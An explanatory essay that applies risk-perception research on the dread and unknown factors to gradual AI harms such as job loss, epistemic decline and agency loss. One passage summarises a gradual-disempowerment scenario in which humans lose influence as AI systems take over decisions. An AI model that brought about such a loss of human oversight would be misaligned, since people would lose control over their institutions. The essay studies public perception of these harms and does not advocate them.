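# Where gradual AI harms fall on the dread and unknown dimensions of risk perception

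## Gradual AI harms and the study of perceived risk

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge things that might harm them. Much of its early work concerned a disagreement over nuclear power. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reports how four groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth.

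The rankings come from work Slovic did in the 1970s with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. *Rating the Risks* (1979) describes how people ordered the items by risk, gave the least risky one a 10 and rated the rest relative to it, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. The researchers then compared these ratings with technical estimates of yearly deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the experts seemed to judge risk by yearly deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Lay people also differed among themselves, and a third group, members of a service organisation called the Active Club, ranked nuclear power eighth.

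The gap between public and expert ratings has lasted. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) describes surveys in which the public consistently rated nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts rated nuclear power and nuclear waste lower than the public did, and X-rays and radon higher. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 survey of 75 American adults that used the original 30 items. The new risk order correlated at 0.83 with the order from 1978 (1 would mean an identical order), with handguns now first and nuclear power second.

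The claim about experts in this contrast is less well supported than its fame suggests. Rowe and Wright, in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. They attributed this to weak methods in the early studies and, in the later ones, to social and demographic factors that affect risk judgements on their own. Their criticism does not affect the finding about lay people, which does not depend on what experts think. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argued more broadly that research in this tradition had relied on the same misleading method throughout, a criticism that replications using that method cannot answer.

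### Two dimensions behind the ratings

In this field, a hazard is anything that can cause harm and that researchers can ask people to rate, such as nuclear power, skiing, food colouring or AI-driven job loss. Its perceived risk is how risky people say it is, as distinct from a technical estimate of the harm it does. To learn what drives perceived risk, Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues had people rate each hazard on nine qualities, or risk characteristics. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can avoid harm through skill or care, whether the harm comes at once or years later, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. In this method, called the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many qualities and the researcher looks for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

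A statistical procedure groups qualities whose ratings rise and fall together into dimensions, usually two. The dread factor combines lack of control, gut-level dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The unknown factor combines unobservable effects, unfamiliar or new effects, and delayed effects.

A hazard can score high on one factor and low on the other. The adults in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study rated food colouring at 2.06 out of 7 for dread, but they thought its harms were delayed (5.65) and poorly known to the people exposed to them (5.04). Nuclear power scored high on both factors. In the 1970s, according to *Rating the Risks*, people placed it at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, while they rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded.

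### Three harms that build up slowly

A gradual AI harm is damage from AI that builds up through many small steps, with no single event that marks it. Three such harms come up often in discussions of AI, and an ordinary case illustrates each.

Job loss, here, means the loss of paid work to AI, including work that an employer never offers. Take a graduate who applies for junior posts at firms that have started giving the junior work to AI systems. Nobody dismisses her. The advertisements get scarcer, she spends a year applying, and no firm ever hires her. The harm consists of a great many separate decisions not to fill a post, and each manager who makes one sees only a small saving. (A mass layoff is also job loss, and it does have a date, so this harm is less purely gradual than the other two.)

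Epistemic decline is a worsening of people's or a society's ability to form true beliefs, through lost skills, reliance on AI or polluted information. Suppose a reader at first checks a chatbot's answers against other sources. They mostly agree, so he checks less, and after some months he stops. No single unchecked answer does much damage, but he has lost the habit that would have let him catch a wrong one, and he has no obvious way to notice the loss.

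Agency loss is a decline in human influence over decisions and institutions as AI system take over work and choices. For example, an office that processes benefit claims might use an AI system to recommend a decision on each one. Staff might at first read the whole file before agreeing, then only the summary, and eventually approve the recommendations routinely, though a person still signs every page. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that steps like these, repeated across the economy, culture and the state, could cause humanity to lose its influence permanently without any AI system setting out to seize power.

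Other writers draw the boundary differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. This account does include an event, but it comes at the end, when public fear may do little good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms in two of the best-known gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

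Specialists nonetheless take harms of this kind seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants picked the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%). The last two are related to agency loss and epistemic decline but are not the same, since power can pass to a few people without passing to machines. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment above 10%, even if governments and companies make practical efforts to reduce it.

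### Alarm cues, and the difference between concern and alarm

Dread and unknown describe how people see a hazard. A separate line of argument asks what makes them react. In a newspaper essay on why global warming caused so little panic, the psychologist Gilbert (2006), in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, proposed that the human brain responds strongly to threats with four features. These are the alarm cues:

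- Intentional: someone appears to mean the harm.
- Immoral: the threat offends people's sense of right and wrong, so that they feel anger or disgust.
- Immediate: the harm falls now, or very soon, and not in some later decade.
- Abrupt: conditions change fast enough for people to notice the change.

The last two cues, immediacy and abruptness, are easy to confuse. A slow leak that is already damaging a house is immediate but not abrupt, while an asteroid due in forty years is abrupt but not immediate. Gilbert later gave a shorter version of the argument in a talk, which Zuckerman (2007) summarized on his blog. In that version, people are good at sensing PAIN, meaning threats that are personal, abrupt, immoral and now. Gilbert's essay relies on everyday examples and reports no experiment, so the cues start out as a plausible hypothesis with less evidence than the dread and unknown factors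 have.

The two schemes also treat delay differently. A delayed effect moves a hazard up the unknown factor, which seems to suggest more worry, whereas Gilbert argues that delay helps keep people calm. Both can be right if delay makes a hazard seem less well understood and less urgent.

That possibility makes it important to separate concern from alarm. Concern is the worry people report when a survey asks, while alarm is felt unprompted and brings demands for action. Americans report a great deal of concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who hold that view at 64% in an October poll. Some of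 the worry is personal. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

Few voters name AI when asked which issue matters most. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% as the second biggest, compared with 29% and 17% for the cost of living. The Puck poll came some months before the other three, and opinion was changing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) dates from September. A poll by the magazine The Argument avoids this timing problem because the same voters answered both kinds of question. A quarter of them thought that AI could lead to human extinction but did not rank it as an important issue.

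None of this measures alarm directly. A list of issues prompts people to think about the issues on it, and a voter who is frightened of AI may be more frightened of the rent. Still, the low ranking is what we would expect if people were concerned but not very alarmed. People react more strongly to data centres, which they can see from the road. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans oppose having one built locally, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed.

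### Why it matters which qualities these harms have

People tend to underestimate undramatic harms. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) described studies in which people judged homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. The causes of death that people overestimated were dramatic, while those they underestimated tended to be unspectacular and to kill one person at a time. Gradual AI harms, such as a graduate losing her career or a reader losing his judgement, happen in roughly the same way.

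If the public acts only after a frightening event, it may not respond in time to harms that produce no such event. In a conversation about its poll, The Argument quoted Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who worried that a crisis might be what makes AI matter more to voters. Delay is a particular problem for agency loss, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken the means, such as votes and economic leverage, that people would use to object.

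People can still come to see a slow harm as serious and cut back on it, even if it lacks the qualities that frighten them. Smoking kills people one at a time, after a long delay, and the adults in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study gave it a low dread rating of 2.69. Yet they ranked it among the riskiest items on the list, and the share of Americans who smoke fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011. However, smoking caused deaths that could be counted, and the decline took decades.

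Job loss, epistemic decline and agency loss therefore have to be placed on the dread and unknown dimensions one quality at a time. No study appears to have had people rate the three separately on the full set of scales. The old questionnaires would also fit them poorly, because they told people to consider the risk of dying, which a clerk who approves a recommendation unread does not face. The workable method is to establish first how each quality affects people's reactions and how good the evidence for that effect is, and then to draw up a cue profile for each harm, a table of which risk characteristics and alarm cues it has, partly has or lacks. An entry counts as measured if researchers have asked people about that quality of that harm, and as inferred if it rests on a description of how the harm works or on ratings of a related hazard, such as AI in general.

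## From ratings to a position on the map

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, set out the procedure that most later maps of perceived risk have followed. In 1969, Chauncey Starr had tried to infer from historical data how much risk a society accepts. He concluded that people tolerate risks roughly 1,000 times greater from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, than from an involuntary hazard, such as food preservatives, that brings the same benefit. His method assumed that society had already found about the right balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, doubts about Starr's assumptions prompted the 1978 study, which asked people directly.

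Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands filled in the questionnaire. Fox-Glassman and Weber reused its nine scales in 2013 and kept closely to the original wording:

| Scale | What people judge | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Whether people take on the risk voluntarily | voluntary | involuntary |
| Immediacy | Whether death or injury comes at once or later | immediate | delayed |
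| Known to those exposed | How precisely the people at risk know the risk | known precisely | not known |
| Known to science | How precisely science knows the risk | known precisely | not known |
| Control | Whether skill or diligence can avert death or serious injury | uncontrollable | controllable |
| Newness | Whether the risk is novel or familiar | new | old |
| Chronic or catastrophic | Whether it kills people one at a time or many at once | chronic | catastrophic |
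| Common or dread | Whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level | common | dread |
| Severity | How likely a mishap or illness is to be fatal | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal |

On most of the scales a high number is the worrying end, but control and newness run the other way.

### From answers to factors

A researcher first chooses the hazards. The 1978 list ranged from swimming and home appliances to handguns and nuclear power. Each of Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated all 30 items on one scale before moving on to the next scale, which encourages people to compare hazards with one another. Each person gave 270 ratings, after first judging risk or benefit.

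The researcher then averages the ratings across people. With 75 participants, about 20,000 ratings became 270 averages, one for each hazard on each scale. Commercial aviation averaged 6.00 on the catastrophic scale and bicycles 2.33. The rest of the analysis uses only these averages, so its cases are the 30 hazards rather than the people who rated them.

In the 2013 data, the two knowledge scales correlated at 0.85 across the 30 hazards, so the risks people thought were poorly understood by science were nearly always ones they thought were poorly understood by those exposed to them. People also tended to see involuntary risks as ones that skill could not avert. The correlation between voluntariness and control was −0.80, which is negative because the two scales run in opposite directions. Dread and severity correlated at 0.75.

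Correlations this strong mean that the nine scales overlap heavily in the information they carry. Principal components analysis, the usual technique here, finds the weighted sum of the scales that varies most from hazard to hazard. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Researchers first standardise each scale to a variance of 1, so the total variance is nine. In 2013 the first factor accounted for 4.23 of the nine, or 47%, and the second for 3.31, or 37%. A third would have added only 6%, so Fox-Glassman and Weber stopped at two.

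A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor, and researchers name each factor after the scales that load heavily on it. They may rotate the factors first. This is like turning a pair of axes drawn through a cloud of points, which changes the points' coordinates but doesn't move the points. Varimax, a common method, chooses the angle that comes closest to making each scale load strongly on one factor and weakly on the other. *Rating the Risks* used this kind of rotation and reported what looked like the same two factors in all four of its groups, including the experts. Fox-Glassman and Weber tried it, found that it did not make their factors easier to interpret, and reported the unrotated ones.

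### A worked factor score

A hazard's position on a factor is a weighted sum of its standardised ratings:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is the hazard's average rating on one scale, standardized by subtracting the mean for all the hazards on that scale and then dividing by their standard deviation. Each w is the factor's weight for that scale.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. This includes the weights, because three hazards are far too few to extract factors from. The newness scale is reversed here, so a high number means the hazard is new.

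| | Kills many at once | Dread | New | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Hair dye | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Ladder | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight for dread factor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Weight for unknown factor | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The dam's rating of 5 for killing many at once is 2 above the mean, and the standard deviation is 2, so its standardised rating is 1. Its standardised dread rating is also 1, and its other two are 0. Its dread score is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1, and its unknown score is −0.1 × 1 = −0.1. Calculated the same way, the hair dye scores −0.1 on dread and 1.1 on unknown, and the ladder scores −1.0 on both.

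If the researcher replaces the ladder with air travel, rated 7, 6, 1 and 2, the dam's ratings stay the same, but they now equal the mean on every scale. With the same weights, the dam's dread score falls from 1.1 to 0. A factor score is relative to the other hazards on the list. AI-driven job loss might score high on dread in a list of kitchen appliances and low in a list of weapons, so a claim that it "scores high on dread" means little without the list.

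The published 2013 averages are detailed enough to calculate positions for real hazards, if each scale's weight is its loading divided by the variance the factor accounts for (the standard choice for unrotated components). Nuclear power is then about 2.9 standard deviations above the average hazard on dread and about 0.75 above it on unknown. Food colouring is about 0.5 standard deviations below average on dread and about 2.1 above it on unknown.

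### The 1987 map

The best-known map, from Slovic's 1987 article, placed 81 hazards using 18 characteristics. The longer questionnaire added qualities such as the threat to future generations and whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. It also split some of the old items into more specific hazards, such as uranium mining, radioactive waste and nuclear reactor accidents. According to Slovic and colleagues, this change had little effect on the factors. Several studies did produce a third factor, for the number of people exposed.

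Radioactive waste, nuclear reactors and DNA technology scored high on both dread and unknown. Microwave ovens, water chlorination and antibiotics scored high on unknown but low on dread, while nerve gas, large dams and commercial aviation were the reverse. Bicycles and power mowers scored low on both.

The map's main result is that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation to reduce it. Experts' risk judgements were much less closely related to the map. In *Rating the Risks*, they were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, even though the experts had described the hazards in much the same way as everyone else.

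These are correlations between averages, and the same people supplied both sets of ratings. Someone who already thinks a technology is dangerous may call it dreadful for that reason, and the design does not rule this out. The map shows which qualities go together with a demand for regulation, but it cannot show that making a hazard more dreadful would increase that demand.

### Repeating the study with new people and more hazards

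Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited their participants online and paid each $3 for about 90 minutes. Their two factors together accounted for 84% of the variance in the nine scales, which is a measure of how well two numbers summarise the scales. The factors also predicted about 60% of the variance in perceived risk, which is how risky people say something is.

Perceived risk rose with the dread score, as before, but fell about as strongly with the unknown score. The items rated riskiest on the list, such as handguns, smoking and fire fighting, have dangers that everybody understands.

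The 1978 link between perceived risk and a wish for action did not reappear in 2013. Participants could say how many times safer each hazard would have to be to be acceptable, and the instructions described an unacceptable risk as one that calls for serious action, such as legislation. In 1978, the riskier an item seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups who answered. In 2013, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Participants rated handguns as the riskiest item, but on average they put that risk at about the acceptable level.

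Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of these hazards have become safer since the 1970s, which could explain why only about a quarter of the judgements were "too risky", compared with half in 1978. Noise in the answers may also have contributed. On average, participants who had judged risks first wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, which is hard to reconcile with the modest risk they gave it. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that people will demand regulation of a hazard because it is high on the map.

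Fox-Glassman and Weber also report that dread had gained influence since 1978, with voluntariness and control now contributing to it. Much of that change seems to come from how the axes were oriented in each analysis. The next table gives the published loadings for both years. Its middle column shows the 1978 loadings after rotating both axes together by 40 degrees, an angle chosen to bring the loadings close to those of 2013.

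| A high rating means | 1978 as published (first factor, second factor) | 1978 turned by 40° (unknown, dread) | 2013 (unknown, dread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89, 0.03 | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70, −0.45 | 0.83, 0.11 | 0.83, −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88, −0.39 | 0.92, 0.27 | 0.98, 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88, −0.28 | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.85, −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83, −0.24 | −0.48, −0.72 | −0.34, −0.88 |
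| Old | −0.87, 0.14 | −0.76, −0.45 | −0.88, −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62, 0.55 | 0.12, 0.82 | −0.18, 0.85 |
| Dread | 0.67, 0.60 | 0.13, 0.89 | −0.20, 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11, 0.91 | −0.50, 0.77 | −0.70, 0.67 |

The published 1978 factors, which Fischhoff and colleagues called "technological risk" and "severity", do not look much like unknown and dread. The dread scale even loads slightly more on the first factor than on the second. After rotation, the factors look very similar to the 2013 pair. Control and voluntariness already belong to dread, and the two factors account for about 42% and 37% of the variance, compared with 59% and 21% as published. This supports the view that the map is stable, but gives less support to the idea that dread matters more now than it did then.

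Some hazards did move between 1978 and 2013. Nuclear power stood apart from everything else on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on the unknown factor. Vaccinations rose on both factors, as did school and college football. Fox-Glassman and Weber call these shifts rough estimates because neither study had a large enough sample to compare the two maps statistically.

A list of 30 hazards is also short. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. People rated each source on the same nine qualities and on how risky or safe it was. The nine scales explained 81.8% of the variance in average perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues tested each prediction on risks they had left out when fitting the model, so this figure is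 much less likely to be a lucky fit than one from 30 hazards would be.

The two-factor structure was less well supported. Two components again summarised almost 80% of the variance in the scales, but most of that came from the first, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component was recognisably dread, and it correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second matched the unknown factor only partly, because some of the scales that should have defined it, such as newness and whether the risk is known, were related at least as strongly to the first. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the division into dread and unknown may oversimplify how people see risk when the list of risks is long. This may be partly because the list ranges from the nearly harmless to the deadly, so a single broad dimension of badness can absorb many of the differences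 that would show up as separate dimensions in a shorter list of recognised hazards.

For a gradual AI harm, this makes a dread score more trustworthy than an unknown score. Being new, delayed or hard to observe may each still matter, but it is less safe to assume that these qualities occur together.

### Averages and the people behind them

Sjöberg objects that the model leaves most of the variance between individuals unexplained. Data from Slovic and colleagues, who developed the method, support him. They reanalyzed 95 lay people's ratings of the original 30 hazards. Across hazards, average ratings of dread and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68. They then tested, one hazard at a time, whether people who found it more dreadful also found it riskier, and the average correlation was only 0.19. The shared variance therefore fell from about 46% to less than 4%. The correlation between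 severity and perceived risk fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

The reply is that explaining why hazards are rated differently and explaining why people differ over the same hazard are separate tasks. Suppose everyone gives nuclear power a 7 for dread and bicycles a 1. Dread then explains very well why people think nuclear power is riskier than cycling, but it cannot explain why one person fears nuclear power more than her neighbour does, because both gave it the same rating. Slovic and colleagues add two technical reasons for the low correlations. Careless answers largely cancel out in an average but not in one person's ratings, and some people avoid the ends of a scale while others use them freely.

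If the first of these arguments is right, the correlations should be stronger in a group of people who really disagree. Slovic and colleagues cite a study by Gardner and others that looked for such a group. Its 367 respondents included carwash attendants, nuclear engineers and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. Their responses about nuclear power alone showed many of the relationships found in comparisons between hazards. Slovic and colleagues describe their own results more cautiously, as modest support for applying the theory to individuals.

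The map's average ratings work for ranking hazards and for placing job loss, epistemic decline and agency loss among them, but they hide differences between people. An average of 4 for dread can mean that everyone feels moderate dread or that half the public is terrified and the other half unmoved, and those two publics would behave very differently. Tiemann and Tiemann, whose work Slovic and colleagues also describe, sorted people by how they combined risks and benefits and found four types. One of these, the polarised type, saw highly beneficial activities as safe and less beneficial ones as risky.

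### Novelty, and the measurement of dread

Sjöberg's second complaint is that novelty matters little, and the older data support him here too. In the 95 lay people's ratings, newness had almost no correlation with perceived risk across hazards. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed a larger set of ratings, made by 175 people, and kept 84 of its 90 hazards. Taken alone, newer hazards were rated higher on both dread and perceived risk. When they added the other qualities, expected deaths and benefits to the analysis, newness made no significant difference. The same was true of voluntariness, which Starr had emphasised. They suggest that voluntariness may be a proxy for other things, such as fairness or personal benefit.

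The 2013 study suggests otherwise. With all nine scales in the model, a hazard rated one point newer was rated about 14 points riskier, on a scale where the riskiest item scored 77. But in the same model, a hazard rated one point more controllable was rated about 15 points riskier, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Individual estimates like these are unstable with nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, so Gregory and Mendelsohn's larger set deserves more weight. Newness alone therefore probably does little to make an AI harm seem risky.

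The third complaint is that the questionnaires measure dread badly. It has some merit, because respondents rate whether *people* dread the hazard. A respondent who feels calm about nuclear power can still answer 7 because she has seen the protests. The dread factor is an even less direct measure of fear, since it combines this one question about feeling with others about deaths, control and catastrophe. A high dread score is therefore good evidence that people see a hazard as grave and beyond their control, but much weaker evidence that they are frightened or alarmed.

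Ratings of perceived risk can also reflect a hazard's benefits. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that hazards which gave people more pleasure received lower ratings for both dread and risk, even though the question concerned only the risk of dying. They conclude that people rate something closer to the harm minus the benefits. If so, a person who enjoys using a chatbot might rate the risk to his judgement lower than the effect alone would warrant.

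### What the researcher's choice of scales leaves out

People can rate only the qualities on the form. The nine scales don't cover whether a hazard is morally wrong, for example. Slovic and colleagues report that when Earle and Lindell let people describe the risks of industrial facilities in their own words, nobody mentioned the danger to future generations, although people had shown concern about it when asked in a questionnaire. When Johnson and Tversky asked people directly how similar various hazards were, respondents put homicide close to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the standard scales were very different from theirs. People may judge a new hazard partly by which other hazards it seems to resemble, and ratings of its individual qualities would then miss part of their reaction.

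Hussain and colleagues measured how much the nine scales miss. They used data from a project in which people see a word and write down the other words that come to mind, and turned each word's associations into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These numbers alone explained 74.9% of the variance in average perceived risk. The nine scales alone explained 81.8%, and adding the numbers raised this to 91.0%. The extra information concerned the feelings a word evokes and how common the word is. So the nine scales capture most of what makes one hazard seem riskier than another, but word associations can predict a sizeable part of the rest.

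Slovic and colleagues left open whether the same two factors would appear if all the hazards belonged to one category, such as railway accidents, which can be collisions, derailments or fires. The question matters here because the three harms all come from AI, while much of the structure of the original maps came from differences between hazards as unlike as bicycles and nuclear reactors.

In more recent research on COVID-19 and mpox, which covered a narrower range of risks, control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the risk objects. In the 2013 data, involuntary exposure had loaded almost equally on unknown (0.64) and dread (0.65). These results suggest that a harm can seem imposed and uncontrollable without also seeming dreadful, so a cue profile for job loss or agency loss needs a separate entry for control.

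## Dread: catastrophic potential, fatality and control

Hazards can score high on dread for different reasons. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey, participants gave surgery and commercial aviation nearly the same rating for gut-level dread, although they thought surgery kills people one at a time and aviation kills many at once. In both cases, the person at risk can do very little to stay alive. The table lists the hazards at each end of five of the survey's scales, with averages out of 7. The last column gives each scale's correlation with gut-level dread across the 30 hazards.

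| Component | Worst-rated hazards | Mildest-rated hazards | Correlation with gut-level dread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut-level dread | Nuclear power 5.28, surgery 4.58, commercial aviation 4.49 | Bicycles 1.61, home appliances 1.78, swimming 1.88 | – |
| Fatal consequences | Nuclear power 5.71, commercial aviation 5.57, handguns 5.53 | Food colouring 2.60, contraceptives 2.75, home appliances 2.88 | 0.75 |
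| Catastrophic (high) or chronic (low) | Commercial aviation 6.00, nuclear power 5.97, general aviation 5.40 | X-rays 2.01, alcohol 2.15, surgery 2.28 | 0.68 |
| Control (a low number means uncontrollable) | Nuclear power 2.19, commercial aviation 2.68, surgery 2.71 | Alcohol 5.62, swimming 5.56, power mowers 5.47 | −0.70 |
| Involuntary exposure | Nuclear power 5.08, pesticides 4.57, electric power 4.24 | Skiing 1.57, alcohol 1.59, mountain climbing 1.61 | 0.39 |

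The survey had no question about a sixth component, the unfair distribution of risks and benefits.

### What raises each rating

The number of deaths does little to explain gut-level dread, the rating closest to a feeling. Gregory and Mendelsohn used regression to estimate the effect of each quality while holding the others constant. Expected yearly deaths clearly raised a hazard's perceived risk but had almost no effect on its dread rating. This finding is somewhat fragile, because expected deaths did predict dread when they collapsed the ratings into three levels. The best predictor of dread was a threat to future generations, and catastrophic potential had a smaller effect. They also report that immediate harm raises dread, but the labels in their table imply that delayed harm does, so it is safer to leave that result aside.

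A slow harm could evoke dread by threatening future generations, which it can do without being sudden or deadly. But Earle and Lindell's respondents never mentioned future generations unprompted, which suggests that someone may have to point out the threat.

The fatality rating measures how deadly a mishap is once it happens, not how many people the hazard kills. *Rating the Risks* reports that ratings of dread and lethality, together with each group's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, almost perfectly predicted the risk judgements of the students and the League of Women Voters. But lethality alone does not make people dread a hazard. The 2013 participants rated the fatality of smoking at 5.08 and motorcycles at 5.14, close to the rating for handguns, yet gave both dread ratings below 3. They also considered both risks voluntary.

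In *Rating the Risks*, fear of disaster could explain much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its yearly deaths, but it explained little about most other hazards on the list. Participants estimated the deaths from each hazard in an average year, and then how many times worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year.

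The images behind these ratings come partly from outside the hazard itself. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people associate nuclear power, but not diagnostic X-rays, with nuclear weapons, which would explain why they dread only nuclear power. Recent news may also matter. Handguns and general aviation each rose by about two points on the catastrophic scale between 1978 and 2013, and Fox-Glassman and Weber note that their August survey followed a mass shooting in Florida and an airliner crash in San Francisco, both in July. Still, people can consider a hazard catastrophic without dreading it much. Railways averaged 5.08 on the catastrophic scale but only 2.47 for dread.

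The control question in the table concerns only what the exposed person can do. Gregory and Mendelsohn describe another version, used in the longer questionnaire, about whether proper action can reduce the likelihood or number of deaths. The two questions could easily get different answers, since people living near a reactor can do almost nothing about an accident while its operators can do a great deal. Researchers studying a harm that comes from institutions have to decide which kind of control to ask about.

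Involuntary exposure has the weakest link to dread in the table. People saw electric power and food preservatives as fairly involuntary, but rated them at only 2.56 and 2.44 for dread. The 2013 participants also thought that the more involuntary hazards brought larger benefits to society. Fox-Glassman and Weber attribute this to societies being more likely to impose a risky technology on their members if the technology is very useful.

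Only the longer questionnaire covered unfairness. A skier takes both the risk and the pleasure, but someone who lives beside a waste dump may bear the risk and get nothing from the factory that fills it. The evidence that unfairness raises dread is mixed. Gregory and Mendelsohn found no significant effect on the seven-point scales, but found one after they collapsed the ratings into three levels. They still list equity among the four qualities that strongly influence dread and perceived risk, which is a stronger claim than their main analysis supports.

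### The problem of harms without deaths

The instructions told people to consider the risk of dying, and four of the nine scales also mention death. Of these four, the delay and control scales also allow for injury, but the fatality and catastrophe scales do not.

A harm that kills nobody gets the lowest possible fatality rating. The catastrophic scale is harder to apply, because it runs from killing people one at a time to killing many at once, and the harm does neither. A respondent could leave the question blank, circle 1 because there are no mass deaths, or read "kills" as "harms". If respondents handle the question differently, their average rating means very little.

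The published 2013 figures can be used to estimate how much this matters. Suppose people saw a hazard exactly as they saw nuclear power, with the same gut-level dread and lack of control, but circled 1 on both of these scales because it killed nobody. Its dread score would be about 0.8 standard deviations above the average hazard, roughly level with handguns, compared with 2.9 for nuclear power. Its score on the unknown factor would be about 1.8, compared with 0.75 for nuclear power, because the less fatal hazards on the list also tended to be less well understood.

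### Rewriting the scales

Environmental damage poses the same problem, since the loss of a wetland may kill no one. To address this, McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995), in *Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk*, drew up a new list of 65 items and 31 scales from discussions in four focus groups, whose members included environmental managers, activists, union members, academics and a high school English class. They then paid 68 students at the University of British Columbia to rate every item on every scale. The students rated harm to "the health and productivity of natural environments", a definition that did not mention human deaths.

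Several of the new scales have a counterpart in the old questionnaire:

| Original scale | Ecological version |
|---|---|
| Whether people dread the risk at gut level | How much negative emotion, such as anger, fear or disgust, you feel about it |
| How likely a mishap is to be fatal | How destructive it is, from no adverse impacts to complete destruction |
| Whether it kills one person at a time or many at once | How many people it affects, and how large an area |
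| Whether you can avoid death or injury by skill or diligence | How well people can control its impact on nature |

The researchers replaced dread because nobody in the focus groups talked about being personally afraid. Participants spoke of sadness, anger, disgust and frustration, and some came close to tears. Asking about fear might have produced low ratings and led the researchers to conclude that people did not much care, which is a risk in any study of non-fatal harms.

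The rewritten scales could be used for items that the old ones could not cover, such as capitalism, consumption levels and the disconnection of modern life from nature, which are neither events nor machines. The students gave slow processes high risk ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the overall risk from ozone depletion at 2.51 and from deforestation at 2.43, compared with 1.28 for earthquakes and 1.04 for floods. Items that provoked more negative emotion were nearly always rated riskier, with a correlation of at least 0.9. So people can rate a harm as grave and feel strongly about it even if it is not sudden or deadly, although this evidence comes from students who were asked about each item and may not show how people react unprompted.

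The structure behind the ratings changed too. McDaniels and colleagues found five factors, which they named impact on species, human benefits, impact on humans, avoidability and knowledge of impacts. Control was now only weakly correlated with risk (−0.22). They suggest this may be because global ecological damage results from billions of individual decisions. A researcher who rewrites the scales therefore can't plot the results on the original dread and unknown dimensions, or assume that lack of control will make a diffuse harm seem riskier.

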